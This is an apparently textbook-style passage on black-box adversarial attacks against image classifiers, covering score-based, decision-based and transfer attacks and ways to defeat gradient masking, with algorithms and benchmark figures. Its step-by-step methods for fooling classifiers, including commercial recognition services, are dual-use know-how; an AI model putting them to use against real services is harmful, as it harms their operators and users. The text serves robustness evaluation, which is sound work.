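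The new sets and AutoAttack did not use equal numbers of queries. AutoAttack stops attacking an image once it succeeds, and it averaged at most about 7,600 queries per image on any model. Under ℓ2, the new sets also did well with only 4,000 queries. On one CIFAR-10 model they reduced robust accuracy to 70.2%, compared with 70.9% for AutoAttack after nearly 7,000 queries. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack kept a small lead at the standard budget, averaging 0.2 points on the 13 models held back for checking, even when the new sets used 12,000 queries. A minimum-norm attack therefore has no clear advantage for measuring accuracy only at 8/255, but it is useful because it also gives accuracy at other perturbation sizes.

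Scionis and colleagues did not include DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack or FAB among their seven attacks, so the results don't rank those three directly. All seven depend on gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that their sets can't properly evaluate a defence whose gradients are useless.

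## Score-based attacks

A score-based attacker can send images to the classifier and read the score of every class, but cannot access the weights or gradients. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes the usual task, which is to start from a correctly classified image and push the margin below zero within a perturbation budget and a query budget. Each image sent to the classifier counts as one query.

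Most services return probabilities instead of logits, but the attacker can still compute the margin as the difference between the logarithms of two probabilities. Softmax divides every exponentiated logit by the same sum, which cancels in the subtraction. For the picture of a cat with logits of 4.1, 3.8 and 0.2, the two highest probabilities are 0.568 and 0.421, and their logarithms differ by 0.30, which is the margin.

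The attacker can use the classifier's scores to calculate the margin for any input, but can't compute the margin's gradient directly. Some attacks estimate the gradient from the margins of nearby inputs. Others try random changes and keep those that reduce the margin.

### Estimating the gradient

The simplest estimate changes one pixel value at a time. Write f for the quantity the attacker wants to lower, such as the margin, eᵢ for a change to pixel value i alone, and h for a small number:

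∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ ( f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

Estimating a full gradient this way takes two queries per pixel value, or 6,144 queries for a 32×32 colour image and 301,056 for a 224×224 one. Twenty steps of PGD on the smaller image would take 122,880 queries, whereas a white-box attacker needs 20 forward and 20 backward passes.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used these differences in *ZOO* (short for zeroth order optimisation, which uses only a function's values) to run the Carlini–Wagner attack without access to the classifier's gradients. To avoid estimating the full gradient, they estimated the derivatives for 128 randomly chosen pixel values at each step and updated only those. For ImageNet, they also searched for a 32×32 perturbation and enlarged it to fit the 299×299 image, which reduced the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072.

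In untargeted attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, ZOO succeeded on every image, with perturbations only slightly larger than those of the white-box attack. On ImageNet it succeeded on 88.9% of images, with perturbations about three times as large as the white-box attack's. Each ImageNet attack could use up to 384,000 queries.

Later attacks change all the pixel values at once, in random directions. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used a method called natural evolution strategies (NES). It draws n random directions u₁ to uₙ, with every entry from a normal distribution, and estimates the gradient as

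∇f(x) ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σᵢ uᵢ · ( f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ) )

σ sets how far from the image the attacker measures. Each direction takes two queries, regardless of the image's size. The bracket shows how steeply f rises along uᵢ, and multiplying by uᵢ assigns that rise to the individual pixel values. The estimate for each pixel value also includes some of the effect of all the others, but this error averages out over many directions. The attacker then takes an ordinary PGD step using the signs of the estimate.

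SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) is nearly the same method. It fills each direction with +1s and −1s, chosen by coin flips. The three-pixel classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) shows how it works:

1. Along (+1, +1, +1), the margin rises at a rate of 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The estimate from this direction is (1.5, 1.5, 1.5), which has the wrong sign for the second pixel.
2. Along (+1, −1, +1), the rate is 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5, and the estimate is (3.5, −3.5, 3.5).
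3. The average of the two is (2.5, −1, 2.5). The sizes are off, but all three signs are right.

Stepping against the sign of this estimate gives the worst perturbation, (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1), after four queries, instead of the six needed to measure the pixels one at a time.

The advantage of random directions grows with the size of the image. Suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 inputs with weights of equal size, and the attacker makes 100 queries before taking a step. One-at-a-time differences reveal 50 of the weights exactly, and moving those 50 pixel values achieves 1.6% of the largest possible drop in the margin. Fifty random directions give a noisy estimate of all 3,072 weights, in which each sign has only about a 55% chance of being right. Moving every pixel value according to its estimated sign still achieves about 10% of the largest drop, since 55% of the changes help and 45% hurt.

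Ilyas and colleagues used NES for targeted attacks on an ImageNet network and succeeded in 99.2% of them at ε = 0.05, with a median of 11,550 queries. They estimated that NES needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than coordinate-by-coordinate methods such as ZOO.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, by Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, compares the three methods on an undefended ImageNet network at ε = 2/255. With 256 difference estimates per step, SPSA reduced accuracy to 29%, NES to 30% and ZOO to 72%. With 8,192 per step, SPSA and NES both reduced it to 0% and ZOO to 10%. The choice between SPSA and NES therefore makes little difference. The comparison probably understates ZOO's strength, because the version tested did not use the technique of enlarging a small perturbation.

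### Random search

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) introduced SimBA in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. Without estimating a gradient, SimBA picks a random direction from a fixed set and adds a small step along it. It keeps the step if the true class's probability falls. Otherwise it tries the opposite step, and if that fails too, it moves on to another direction. An update takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average.

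The directions are at right angles to one another and SimBA never reuses one, so after T steps of length s the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of at most s·√T. With s = 0.2, 400 steps give a length of at most 4. A direction can be a single pixel value or a smooth wave pattern across the image. Wave patterns work better on ImageNet. In a test on one image, 98% of them lowered the true class's probability when either added or subtracted, compared with 73% of single pixel values.

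On an undefended ImageNet network, SimBA succeeded on 98.6% of images with an average of 1,665 queries, while the NES attack succeeded on 85.4% with an average of 28,174 queries.

Square Attack is the random search that evaluators now use most, partly because it belongs to the AutoAttack suite. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, describe versions for ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ version works as follows:

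1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour channel by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose a square patch at a random position.
3. For each colour channel, flip a coin and set the perturbation to +ε or −ε throughout the patch. Clip any pixel value that leaves the range from 0 to 1.
4. Query the classifier. Keep the patch if the margin is lower than the lowest so far, and otherwise undo it.
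5. Repeat from step 2, with smaller patches as the search goes on, until the margin is negative or the queries run out.

Each of the first patches covers 5% of the image, or 50×50 pixels of a 224×224 image. In a run of 10,000 queries, the patch area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries, which reduces the side to 3 pixels. Shrinking the patches serves the same purpose as shrinking the steps in Auto-PGD. Patches can overlap, so a later patch can correct an earlier one, whereas SimBA never revisits a direction.

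The patches are square because the first layer of most image networks slides small square filters over the image, and a filter's output changes most when the perturbation covers its whole window. A 36-pixel patch can fully cover a 3×3 filter in 16 positions if it measures 6×6, in 10 if it measures 3×12, and in none if it measures 2×18.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the design on 1,000 ImageNet images. Square patches with one sign per colour channel took 73 queries on average, compared with 401 for changing the same number of scattered pixels, each with its own random signs. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised the average for square patches from 73 to 91. All these variants eventually succeeded on every image, so the design affected only the number of queries needed.

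The next table compares Square Attack with two older attacks on ordinarily trained ImageNet networks, at ε = 0.05 and with at most 10,000 queries. Bandits is a successor to NES that reuses information from earlier steps, and SignHunter searches directly for the signs of the gradient. The averages include only successful attacks.

| Attack | Inception v3: failures | Average queries | ResNet-50: failures | Average queries |
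|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4% | 957 | 1.4% | 727 |
| SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 0.1% | 129 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 0.0% | 73 |

On a third network, VGG, the median was a single query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images.

### Comparisons with newer attacks

Square Attack still compared well with two newer methods in 2025. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) tests an attack that moves a group of candidate perturbations towards the ones with the lowest loss. With square patches, this attack failed on 1.2% of ImageNet images for the first of three networks and needed 227 queries on average, while Square Attack failed on 0.3% and needed 197. Neither attack failed on the other two networks.

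*Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) reports that Square Attack succeeded on all 100 test images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The paper's own method found much smaller perturbations but succeeded less often on ImageNet. Square Attack uses the whole perturbation budget from the start and stops at its first success, so comparing perturbation sizes puts it at a disadvantage. For a test at a fixed ε, success rate is more relevant.

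*Superpixel Attack* (2025) replaces the squares used in the search with regions that follow the image's content. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes BruSLe (2024) as the state of the art for ℓ0 budgets.

*Random Logit Scaling*, *Dashed Line Defense* and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) propose defences against score-based attacks. Random logit scaling multiplies the logits by a random positive factor, which makes the scores a poor guide for an attacker but removes no adversarial examples. An evaluator with access to the weights can still find them by using the original logits.

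### Why use one with full access?

An evaluator who has the weights can compute gradients directly, which takes far less computation than estimating them from queries. But a score-based attack uses only the scores, so it can still make progress on classifiers whose gradients are missing, zero or misleading. It also compares points a measurable distance apart, while a gradient describes only how the classifier behaves immediately around one point.

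Uesato and colleagues used SPSA for this purpose in 2018. They attacked two defences that change the image before classifying it. The first compresses the image as a JPEG, an operation with no useful derivative. The second, PixelDefend, uses a model of natural images to move the image towards the classifier's training data, and the gradients vanish when backpropagated through this long process. Uesato and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained network, although they had no reason to distrust its gradients.

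| Defence | Test | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, ε = 2/255 | 15% (transfer) | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 75% (transfer) | 10% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 47% (PGD) | 51% |

The earlier attacks on the first two defences were transfer attacks, which used adversarial examples from the undefended network. PixelDefend's original evaluation had also included a gradient attack on the whole system, but the transfer attack was stronger. Uesato and colleagues could test PixelDefend on only 100 images. The resulting sampling error of about 3 points is far too small to explain the 65-point drop. They warned that a search using more computation might fool the classifier on still more images. The paper's other large drops, such as a fall from 75% to 0% for a denoising network, came from gradient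 attacks on the complete system.

On the adversarially trained network, SPSA did slightly worse than PGD and broke only 0.2% of images that PGD had missed. This is evidence that misleading gradients were not inflating the score, though it doesn't prove that PGD found nearly everything.

Square Attack has exposed similar failures. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained for ℓ∞ robustness, using ℓ2 perturbations with ε = 2. PGD with 100 restarts reduced accuracy to 59.8%, while a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 16.7%. Accuracy was still 80.1% under Bandits and 95.9% under SignHunter, so attacks that don't use the true gradient can also fail. Bandits estimates gradients from small differences, and these estimates can have the same faults as the gradients themselves.

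Croce and Hein found another case in a CIFAR-10 network by Xiao and colleagues, whose accuracy was 32.3% under targeted Auto-PGD but 20.4% under Square Attack. On all nine MNIST networks in the same study, Square Attack did at least as well as every gradient-based attack in AutoAttack, and on one it lowered accuracy by a further 5.6 points. When a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one, the evaluator should suspect that the gradient-based attack is not working properly.

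### Limits

The main drawback of score-based attacks is the number of queries they need. The SPSA tests of Uesato and colleagues allowed 100 steps per image, with 8,192 difference estimates per step and two queries per estimate, for a total of more than 1.6 million queries. On a commercial service, queries also cost money. Ilyas and colleagues cite a price of $2.40 per thousand, at which a million would cost $2,400. Because results depend so heavily on the query limit, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, say it is good practice to state the query and computing budget in black-box tests.

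Score-based attacks also need reliable scores. If a classifier gives slightly different scores each time, the attacker can't tell whether a small change came from the perturbation or from chance. Dong and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 defence that adds random noise inside the network. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy was 79.7% under NES and 78.7% under SPSA, but 23.5% under a white-box iterative attack. Averaging repeated queries reduces the noise but multiplies the number of queries needed. Croce and Hein averaged 20 queries for each decision in Square Attack and limited it to 1,000 updates. One randomised defence still had 78.6% accuracy under this attack, compared with 48.8% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.

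Rounding can also hide small changes in the scores. Suppose a two-class classifier has a margin of 4.00, and a perturbation lowers it to 3.95. The true class's probability falls from 0.982 to 0.981, but a service that reports two decimals returns 0.98 both times. A difference estimate is then zero, and Square Attack rejects a useful patch. Larger trial changes are more likely to show up in the rounded score. Rounding the input can have the same effect. ZOO estimates differences with h = 0.0001, about a fortieth of the gap between adjacent pixel values in an ordinary image file, so a service that accepts only such files would receive the same image twice.

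Some services return only the top few scores. Ilyas and colleagues designed a targeted attack for this case that starts from an image of the target class and gradually moves it towards the original image, keeping the target among the reported classes. With only the top class and its score available, the attack succeeded on 93.6% of images, but the median number of queries rose from 11,550 to 49,624.

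When a network's gradients are reliable, a good gradient attack usually gives a lower estimate of robust accuracy than a score-based attack. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, Croce and Hein measured 53.1% with Square Attack, about 9 points more than with targeted Auto-PGD. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network at ε = 4/255, robust accuracy was 46.8% under Square Attack and 27.7% under targeted Auto-PGD, so Square Attack alone would have overstated that network's robustness by at least 19 points.

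## Decision-based and transfer attacks

Some services return only a label, such as "cat", and no scores. If an attacker lowers the margin of a cat picture from 0.3 to 0.1, the label stays the same, so the attacker can't tell that the change helped. The label is informative only near the decision boundary, where the margin is zero and a tiny change to the image can alter the label.

Decision-based attacks, also called hard-label attacks, start from an input that the classifier already misclassifies. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes the usual workflow, in which the attacker tries random noise or other images until the classifier gets one wrong, then uses label queries to shrink the perturbation. Most of these attacks are minimum-norm attacks.

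### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the first such attack that worked on ImageNet networks. It goes as follows:

1. Draw images of random noise until the classifier gives one a different label from the original image. For a targeted attack, start from an image of the target class.
2. Take a random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original image, and query the classifier.
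3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step straight towards the original and query again.
4. Keep the new image if its label is wrong. Otherwise, return to the previous one.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the steps towards the original have shrunk to almost nothing.

The attack adjusts its step sizes. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of the sideways steps should leave the image misclassified. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the boundary's shape, and the attack shortens them.

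On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the Boundary Attack's median ℓ2 perturbation was about 15% larger than DeepFool's and a third smaller than the Carlini–Wagner attack's. But the Boundary Attack used an average of 1.2 million queries per image, while DeepFool needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes and the Carlini–Wagner attack needed 16,000 of each.

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models that recognise brands and celebrities, using only the top name each returned. They found adversarial examples, but most needed larger perturbations than those for ImageNet networks, and some had slightly visible noise.

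### HopSkipJump

When a step fails, the Boundary Attack discards it and gains little information from the query. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses failures as well as successes to estimate the boundary's orientation. Saving queries mattered in practice because Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests per minute at the time. At that rate, 1.2 million queries for a single image would have taken 11 hours.

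Each round of HopSkipJump has three parts:

1. **Find the boundary.** Draw a straight line from the misclassified image to the original and query its midpoint. Keep the half whose ends have different labels, and repeat.
2. **Estimate the normal**, the direction at right angles to the boundary. From the boundary point x, query B points x + δu_b, where each u_b is a random direction of length 1 and δ is a small distance. Record φ_b = +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right.
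3. **Step away from the boundary.** Move along the estimated normal by the current distance to the original, divided by √t in round t. Halve the step until the new image has a wrong label.

The estimate in the second part is

v = (1 / (B − 1)) · Σ_b (φ_b − φ̄) · u_b

where φ̄ is the average of the φ_b. Directions that lead to wrong labels pull v towards them, directions that lead to right labels push it away, and the sideways parts tend to cancel. Subtracting φ̄ reduces the error when x is slightly off the boundary and most of the queries give the same answer.

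Binary search takes few queries because each one halves the remaining segment. After ten queries, the attacker has located a boundary crossing to within 1/1024 of the original segment's length. If the two images are 10 apart under ℓ2, the error is less than 0.01. HopSkipJump needs more precision because the steps of length δ are so short that they would all land on the same side of the boundary if x were too far from it. With its ℓ2 settings, the search takes 18 queries for a CIFAR-10 image.

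Estimating the normal takes many more queries, because a label gives less information than a score. For the three-pixel classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5), SPSA found all three signs from the scores along two coin-flip directions. At the boundary, the label along any coin-flip direction depends only on the sign of the first pixel's change, because 2 is greater than 1 + 0.5, so these label queries can't reveal the other two signs. HopSkipJump avoids this problem by drawing directions uniformly from a sphere, using 100 in the first round and more in later rounds.

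The table gives the median ℓ2 distance that Chen and colleagues measured after a given number of queries per image:

| Test | Attack | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
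| | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump is much faster, but it still converges slowly on large images. In the untargeted ImageNet attack, the median distance after 5,000 queries was nearly three times the distance after 20,000, so stopping at 5,000 would have overstated robustness. The attack was still improving at 25,000 queries, when the experiment ended.

### Searching over directions: Sign-OPT and RayS

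Another approach is to search for the direction in which the boundary is closest. Let g(θ) be the distance from the original image to the boundary in direction θ. The attacker wants the θ that minimizes g, but each measurement of g requires a full binary search.

*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to compare two nearby directions with a single query. The attacker already knows g(θ), the distance to the decision boundary in the current direction θ, and queries the image at that same distance in the new direction. If the classifier mislabels that image, the boundary is closer in the new direction. Sign-OPT combines 200 of these comparisons to estimate the gradient of g, updates θ, and measures the new distance by binary search.

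On 100 ImageNet images, Sign-OPT's average ℓ2 distance was 23.19 after 4,000 queries, 2.99 after 30,000 and 1.21 after 160,000. The Boundary Attack reached 4.62 after 160,000 queries, and the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack reached 1.51. So a label-only attack can match a strong white-box attack, given enough queries.

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, worked out how accurate the gradient estimate is. For q random directions at right angles to one another and d pixel values, the expected cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients is close to

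√( 2q / (πd) )

A perfect estimate would have a cosine of 1. With 200 directions, the formula gives 0.20 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.02 for a 299×299 ImageNet image, so the ImageNet estimate is nearly at a right angle to the true gradient. Measuring the exact slope along the same 200 directions would raise the CIFAR-10 figure only to about 0.26. Most of the error therefore comes from trying so few directions, and the error grows with image size.

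RayS (Chen and Gu, 2020) is an ℓ∞ attack that doesn't estimate gradients and has no step size to tune. It considers only directions that change every pixel value by the same amount, up or down. It starts with every value going up, then flips the signs of large blocks of values, followed by smaller and smaller blocks. It tests each flip with one query at the shortest distance found so far. If the classifier still labels that point correctly, RayS rejects the flip. Otherwise, it runs a binary search to find the new distance.

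RayS succeeded on 99.8% of images against an ordinary ImageNet network at ε = 0.05, with at most 10,000 queries per image. Under the same conditions, Sign-OPT succeeded on 36.0% and HopSkipJump on 19.9%. RayS used a median of 296 queries. Sign-OPT is at a disadvantage in this comparison because Cheng and colleagues designed it for ℓ2.

### Transfer attacks

In a transfer attack, the attacker searches for adversarial examples on a stand-in network, often called a surrogate, and queries the target only to test them. The surrogate may be a public network or one the attacker trains on similar data. This can work because adversarial examples for one network often fool others.

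The strongest attack on the stand-in isn't always the one that transfers best, because it may exploit quirks that the target doesn't share. One remedy is momentum. The momentum iterative method keeps a running sum of gradients and follows its sign:

gₖ₊₁ = μ · gₖ + ∇ₓ Loss(xₖ, y) / ‖∇ₓ Loss(xₖ, y)‖₁

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(gₖ₊₁) )

The constant μ sets how much of the earlier sum to keep. The sum gives more weight to changes that raise the loss at many points along the path than to changes that raise it at only one.

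Another remedy is to attack an ensemble of stand-ins at once, for example by maximising their average loss. A perturbation that fools several networks is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one of them. Brendel and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues in which ensemble attacks reached success rates of up to 100% in some settings.

Researchers have proposed many other variations. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), which assembles 98 undefended and 92 defended classifiers for transfer tests, covers six types of attack. These improve the gradient updates, use ensembles, transform the image during the search, use a different loss, modify the stand-in, or train a network to generate perturbations. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed hundreds of papers in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*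 and concluded that the lack of a standard evaluation framework may have biased published comparisons of these attacks.

### Stand-ins trained on the target's own answers

An attacker who can query the target can make the stand-in resemble it more closely. The attacker collects images, records the label the target assigns to each, and trains the stand-in on those labels instead of the true ones. If there are too few images, the attacker can generate synthetic ones and label them the same way.

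Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2021), in *Beware the Black-Box*, used this method to test nine defences published in 2018 or later. They call it an adaptive black-box attack because the stand-in adapts to the defence. The ℓ∞ budgets were 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. For each defence, they trained a stand-in on its labels and ran six gradient-based attacks on the stand-in. The momentum method was the strongest of the six against undefended networks.

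Each defence's score was its accuracy under attack minus the accuracy of an undefended network under the same attack. On each dataset, seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 percentage points. Some did only as well as the undefended network or slightly worse.

The exceptions on CIFAR-10 were Buffer Zones and The Odds are Odd. Buffer Zones runs several networks on differently transformed copies of the image and rejects the image unless they all agree. The Odds are Odd adds noise to copies of the image and applies a statistical test to the logits. The strongest version of Buffer Zones gained 66.7 points under the momentum attack but lost 17 points of clean accuracy. The Odds are Odd gained 31.9 points under the same attack. On Fashion-MNIST, the exceptions were Buffer Zones and Barrage of Random Transforms, which applies a random series of image transformations.

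On Fashion-MNIST, training the stand-in on the target's answers rather than on the true labels raised the momentum attack's success rate by at least 20 percentage points on seven of the defences. A test with an ordinary stand-in would have made those seven look considerably more robust.

Even the large gains are weak evidence of robustness. Both defences that did well on CIFAR-10 reject suspicious images, which leaves the attacker with fewer labelled images for training the stand-in, as Mahmood and colleagues point out. Part of the gain may therefore come from a worse stand-in. Mahmood and colleagues also note that earlier researchers had exposed flaws in The Odds are Odd with a white-box attack. A small gain doesn't prove that a defence is weak, since a defence can't gain much if the attack already fails on the undefended network.

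### Combining stand-ins with label queries

A stand-in's gradient can also guide a decision-based attack. Ma and colleagues add this gradient to the random directions that Sign-OPT tries. The attack then queries the target to measure how useful the gradient is, so a poor stand-in gets little weight.

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, added momentum to the search over directions. They call the result ARS-OPT, or PARS-OPT when it also uses stand-ins. The table shows the average ℓ2 distance in untargeted attacks on two ImageNet networks:

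| Attack | Inception-v4: 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries | Swin Transformer: 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 | 45.86 | 10.64 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 8.79 | 53.40 | 9.90 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 41.91 | 7.21 |
| ARS-OPT with smaller random patterns | 25.02 | 3.92 | 23.04 | 3.99 |
| PARS-OPT with two stand-ins | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.73 | 3.23 |

Momentum alone helped on the Swin Transformer but not on Inception-v4. The larger gains came from using surrogate models and from drawing the random directions as 56×56 patterns, which leaves far fewer dimensions to search.

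Xu and colleagues also attacked CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. They counted an attack as successful when the root-mean-square change per pixel value was at most about 8/255. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT had succeeded on 19.4% of images and ARS-OPT on 30.7%. PARS-OPT had succeeded on 65.8% with one stand-in model, 69.1% with the other, and 78.8% with both.

### What these attacks can reveal

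Decision-based attacks use neither gradients nor scores, so they can break defences that only make gradients and scores useless to an attacker. Brendel and colleagues tested defensive distillation, which makes the gradients of cross-entropy vanish. FGSM failed completely on the distilled networks, but the Boundary Attack still found adversarial examples, at distances only 8% greater than on the ordinary network for MNIST and about 50% greater for CIFAR-10.

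Chen and Gu found less obvious cases among five CIFAR-10 networks, all of which had some form of adversarial training. They used 1,000 images, a budget of ε = 0.031, and up to 40,000 queries per image for RayS. The table gives the percentage still correct:

| Training method | No attack | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss | RayS | HopSkipJump | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.4 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 54.0 | 76.8 | 85.1 |
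| TRADES | 85.4 | 56.3 | 55.3 | 57.3 | 71.6 | 84.0 |
| Sensible Adversarial Training | 91.9 | 60.1 | 57.9 | 42.5 | 66.6 | 88.2 |
| Feature Scattering | 91.3 | 70.4 | 54.8 | 44.5 | 70.0 | 87.1 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.0 | 75.3 | 68.9 | 46.9 | 70.5 | 84.2 |

The last three networks looked the most robust under 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy. RayS reversed the ranking, lowering the accuracy of Adversarial Interpolation by 28 points. Chen and Gu suggest that the losses used in PGD can be a poor indicator of which images are close to being misclassified, while RayS compares distances to the decision boundary directly.

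### Why surviving them proves little

The last two columns of the same table show how much a weak decision-based attack can overstate robustness. Sign-OPT barely reduced the accuracy of any network, and HopSkipJump left the network with standard adversarial training at 76.8%, although PGD had shown that its true robust accuracy was at most 50.6%. Relying on either attack would have made robustness look more than 25 points higher than it was. RayS came within about 4 points of PGD on the first two networks, but each surviving image could take 40,000 forward passes, compared with 100 forward and 100 backward passes for PGD.

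Randomness makes the problem worse, because if a classifier gives different labels for the same image near the boundary, a binary search can continue in the wrong half of the segment. Chen and colleagues saw HopSkipJump become unstable on a defence that takes a vote over random points around the image, and had to make the binary search less precise. Mahmood and colleagues left query attacks out of their study because even a little random noise can defeat these attacks. A defence can also add an "unknown" class for uncertain images, which makes the boundary harder to find.

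A transfer attack can fail simply because the stand-in is unlike the target. For example, attacks made with an ordinarily trained stand-in were far less effective against the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues than attacks made with an adversarially trained one. Mahmood and colleagues also cite evidence that deeper or more complex networks resist transfer better, and suggest that this partly explains the modest gains of one defence that puts extra layers in front of the classifier.

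Engineers can train a network specifically to resist transfer attacks. Brendel and colleagues describe a method by Tramèr and colleagues that trains a network on adversarial examples from several fixed stand-in networks. This defense withstood nearly every attack in a 2017 competition. However, a network that resists perturbations made for other networks may still be vulnerable to perturbations made for it.

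## Gradient masking

A classifier has gradient masking if adversarial examples exist within the budget but its gradients do not help an attacker find them. A gradient-based attack then fails as it would on a robust classifier, which has no adversarial examples within the budget, even though a different search would succeed.

The one-pixel image on which FGSM failed shows the difference. An attacker may change its pixel by any d between −0.1 and 0.1, the margin is 0.02 − d + 10d², and the classifier is wrong on about 22% of that range. Suppose the original pixel value is 0.5 and an engineer adds a defence that rounds the pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.05 before classification. Every d between 0.025 and 0.075 now has the same effect as d = 0.05, where the margin is −0.005. The classifier is therefore wrong on 25% of the range, so the defence has made it slightly easier to fool. But a tiny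 change to the pixel no longer changes the rounded value, so the derivative is zero. PGD multiplies its step size by the sign of the derivative, which is also zero, so it never leaves the original image. Unless a random start landed between 0.025 and 0.075, an evaluator would record the image as robust.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied gradient masking that results from how a defence works, which they call obfuscated gradients. They describe three kinds (shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients) and an attack technique for each.

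### Shattered gradients

A shattered gradient is one that doesn't exist or is wrong. The usual cause is an operation without a useful derivative, such as rounding or JPEG compression, but numerical instability can also cause it.

The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence in the forward pass and replaces the troublesome operation with a smooth substitute in the backward pass only. Many defences first clean the image with some function g and then pass it to an ordinary network f. Since a cleaned image looks much like the original, g(x) is close to x, and the simplest substitute for g is a function that changes nothing and has a derivative of 1. The attacker then uses

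∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, computed at the point g(x)

In the one-pixel example, the slope of the margin at the rounded value is −1. A step of 0.02 takes d to 0.02, which still rounds to 0, so the slope is −1 again. The next step takes d to 0.04, which rounds to 0.05, and the classifier is wrong.

BPDA works for any layer that has a smooth approximation. Each gradient is slightly inaccurate, so the attack usually needs more steps. If the attacker also uses the substitute in the forward pass, they are searching for mistakes in a different classifier. Athalye and colleagues found that this failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective than BPDA against another defence.

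### Stochastic gradients

Some defences make random choices each time they classify an image, for example by resizing it by a random amount. The gradient from one run depends on the choices in that run, and a perturbation that works for them may fail the next time. Expectation over transformation (EOT) uses an average instead. At each step the attacker draws k random transformations t₁ to tₖ and follows

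(1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ Loss(tᵢ(x), y)

This works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. Suppose one pixel's derivative is −1 in 60% of runs and +1 in the other 40%. On average the loss rises when the pixel gets darker, but a single run gives the wrong sign 40% of the time. Averaging 101 runs reduces that to about 2%. In practice fewer runs are often enough, because errors also cancel over the attack's many steps. Athalye and colleagues averaged 10 runs per step against one randomised defence.

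### Vanishing and exploding gradients

A defence may run a long optimisation loop before it classifies the image. The backward pass through this loop multiplies one factor for each repetition, so the gradient can become too small or too large for an attacker to use. For example, a hundred factors of 0.5 give about 10⁻³⁰, and a hundred factors of 1.5 give about 4 × 10¹⁷.

Reparameterisation avoids differentiating through the loop. Let g again be the function that cleans the image. The attacker finds a differentiable function h whose outputs g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z), and then searches over z instead of over the pixels. For these images the defended classifier f(g(h(z))) reduces to f(h(z)), so the attacker can compute its gradient without going through g.

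Defense-GAN is a natural target for this method. It contains a generator G, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture of a handwritten digit. Before classifying an image, it uses gradient descent to look for the closest picture that G can produce, and classifies that picture instead. Athalye and colleagues searched for a z that minimises

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is a loss that pushes the classifier towards a wrong answer. They ran 50,000 steps for each image, which took less than a minute, and succeeded every time. The average perturbation was 46% larger than the one needed to fool the undefended classifier.

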